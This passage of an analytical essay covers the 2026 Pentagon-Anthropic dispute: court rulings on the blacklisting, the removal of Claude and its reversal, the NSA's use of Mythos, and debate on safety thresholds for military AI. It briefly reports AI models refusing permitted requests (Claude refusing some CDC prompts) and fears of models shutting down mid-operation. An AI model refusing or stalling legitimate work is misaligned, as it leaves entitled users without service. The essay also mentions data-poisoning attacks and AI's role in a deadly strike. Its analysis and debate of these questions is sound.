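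Hegseth had used two laws, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the company could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, but the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly during an operation.

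The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the technology than on the law, because a company that cannot access a model after delivery may still have trained it to refuse certain requests. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon, however, used a separate version and tested each model before approving it.

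On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, reports that a bipartisan group of former officials supported a rehearing and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

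### The purge and its reversal

The Pentagon had meanwhile started removing Claude. On 5 March its chief information officer gave the department 180 days to take Anthropic's products off all its systems, and extended the ban to contractors. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to finish removing them by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), which cites a memo obtained by Breaking Defense. The Air Force also warned many of the largest military contractors that month that they could lose all their Pentagon business if their weapons and control software still contained Anthropic products after the deadline.

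Within a month the contractors learned they could ignore the instruction for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*. Senior officials at the National Security Agency (NSA) had argued that it would be much harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems without Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. The NSA had kept its access despite the ban, and the government was testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. A former senior official said stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament". Such objections probably contributed to the reversal, though the Air Force may also have been worried about the pending court cases.

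Hegseth used the fear of falling behind to justify demanding models without restrictions, and defenders of Mythos used the same fear to justify continuing to work with the company that had refused him.

In early September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban on Anthropic despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). A week later Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said that troops preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had an interest in describing the change as an improvement.

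Michael's better argument was that the Pentagon should never have relied on one model, because the leading company changes often. But for the same reason, a buyer in a race would want to keep every leading company available. By excluding Anthropic, Hegseth showed that he cared more about controlling how the armed forces could use AI than about having every leading model. He may also have expected the remaining models to be good enough.

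### Responses in China and among allies

It will be hard to tell how much the memo affects the Chinese armed forces, which were planning for intelligentized warfare long before 2026. A new Chinese military AI programme this year could be a response to Hegseth, to ChatGPT, or to plans from 2017.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese officials want to limit the competition. In August 2026, *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* reported that some of them had been privately discussing AI arms control, although nobody knew how it would work. Evan Medeiros, a former US National Security Council official, said that China seemed more willing to talk about AI than about nuclear weapons or missile defence. He thought Chinese officials saw a gap in ability that might favour the United States.

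If Medeiros is right, the American lead may have made China readier to negotiate, which is an argument for building a lead. That readiness would also cast doubt on Hegseth's assumption that the race will last for the foreseeable future. Chinese officials could, however, be hoping to slow the United States down. In Roussel and colleagues' model, that motive would not matter as long as both governments preferred a joint pause to a race.

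Allies have less reason to react, because Hegseth mostly mentioned them as a source of access, investment and ideas. Britain's plans for more autonomous systems date from 2025, so the memo cannot have prompted them. Allied governments may have learned more from the Trump administration's handling of Mythos than from the memo. The administration briefly cut off access to the model for all foreigners, including some who had helped build it. An ally that depends on American models could reasonably conclude that it needs some of its own.

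### The case for moving fast

Hegseth could have supported his strategy with evidence that he left out of the public memo. Chinese hackers had broken into American communications networks, water systems and power grids in the campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. American experts estimated that China's best AI models were six months or less behind America's. China was a real and close rival, whereas the Soviet missile force of 1961 was far behind America's.

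The American armed forces also adopt technology slowly, which is why Scharre thought a short lead in the laboratory meant little. The 30-day rule directly addresses this problem. If American forces can use a new model after one month and Chinese developers need six months to match it, American forces will have it for at least five months before their rivals have anything as good. Under the old delays, the lead would have disappeared long before American forces could use the model.

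Some of the benefits were already visible. The NSA fought to keep Mythos because the model was finding real weaknesses, and the official who complained about GenAI.mil did so after finding Claude much better at home.

There is also a democratic argument for the contract rule. AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. It agrees that courts should review national security decisions and that companies may refuse to sell to the military. But it objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Many people who share Amodei's worries about autonomous weapons might still not want a chief executive to decide when the country can use them.

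The weakness in this argument is that a lawful use can still be a bad idea. American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" does not settle whether a particular model is reliable enough to control one. Amodei objected mainly on grounds of reliability, and Hegseth responded by saying who should decide.

In November 2026 Newsweek reported that US officials partly blamed over-reliance on AI for a strike in the Iran war that killed about 120 children at a school. The officials also blamed outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. The military confirmed that it used AI tools but said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Palantir, which supplied the targeting system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

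### How safe is safe enough

Nine months before the memo, Khlaaf and West argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that talk of an AI race was leading Americans to abandon established limits on risk. They distinguish between risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society is willing to bear, and a risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act. Engineers need a threshold before they can show that a system is safe enough.

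Safety engineers often express such thresholds as failure rates. One common scale has four levels. The strictest allows a protective system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and the loosest at most once in ten. Hegseth set a maximum number of days for the department to deploy a model, but he did not set a maximum failure rate.

Khlaaf and West trace this way of thinking to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr wanted experts to measure risks and elected governments to decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and West point out that he and his colleagues developed these methods during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so a race with China does not justify dropping them. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a country must give up safety limits to compete. But the Cold War armed forces were less careful than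 this history implies. Starr's best-known limits were for civilian power stations, and American bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed several times.

They also argue that nobody can certify an AI model as safe in general. Aviation regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements. A model that writes good reports may still be poor at identifying targets. Hegseth wanted offices to accept each other's security approvals more quickly. This saves time when two offices use a model in the same way, but an approval for office work is weak evidence of how the model will perform in combat.

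Khlaaf and West mainly warn that haste could cause the defeat it is meant to prevent. Commercial models give an enemy new ways to attack, such as tampering with their training data. If the United States puts these models into its weapons and command systems because it fears falling behind China, Chinese hackers may find those systems easier to disrupt. The United States would then have fallen behind partly because it feared doing so, even if China had built nothing new in response. American officials might well blame Chinese skill and overlook how their own decisions contributed.

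The warning is plausible, but Khlaaf and West support it mainly with known weaknesses in AI models, not with military failures. They also doubted that AI had achieved much in military use, and the NSA's reliance on Mythos has since weakened that argument. Their case for thresholds does not depend on that argument, though, because a model can be very useful and still fail too often for a particular job.

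Khlaaf and West mostly blamed AI companies and AI safety organisations for lowering safety thresholds, accusing them of replacing strict engineering standards with vague tests of their own. That account does not fully fit the events of 2026, when Anthropic said its model was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and the government punished it. Khlaaf and West would not want Anthropic to set the threshold either, since they think that is a job for democratic institutions. AFPI says much the same about decisions in war. But Hegseth did not set a threshold when he took the decision away from the company. He asked for monthly figures on how quickly the lead projects deploy AI, and for measures of its use and its effect on missions, but not for a count of how often it fails.
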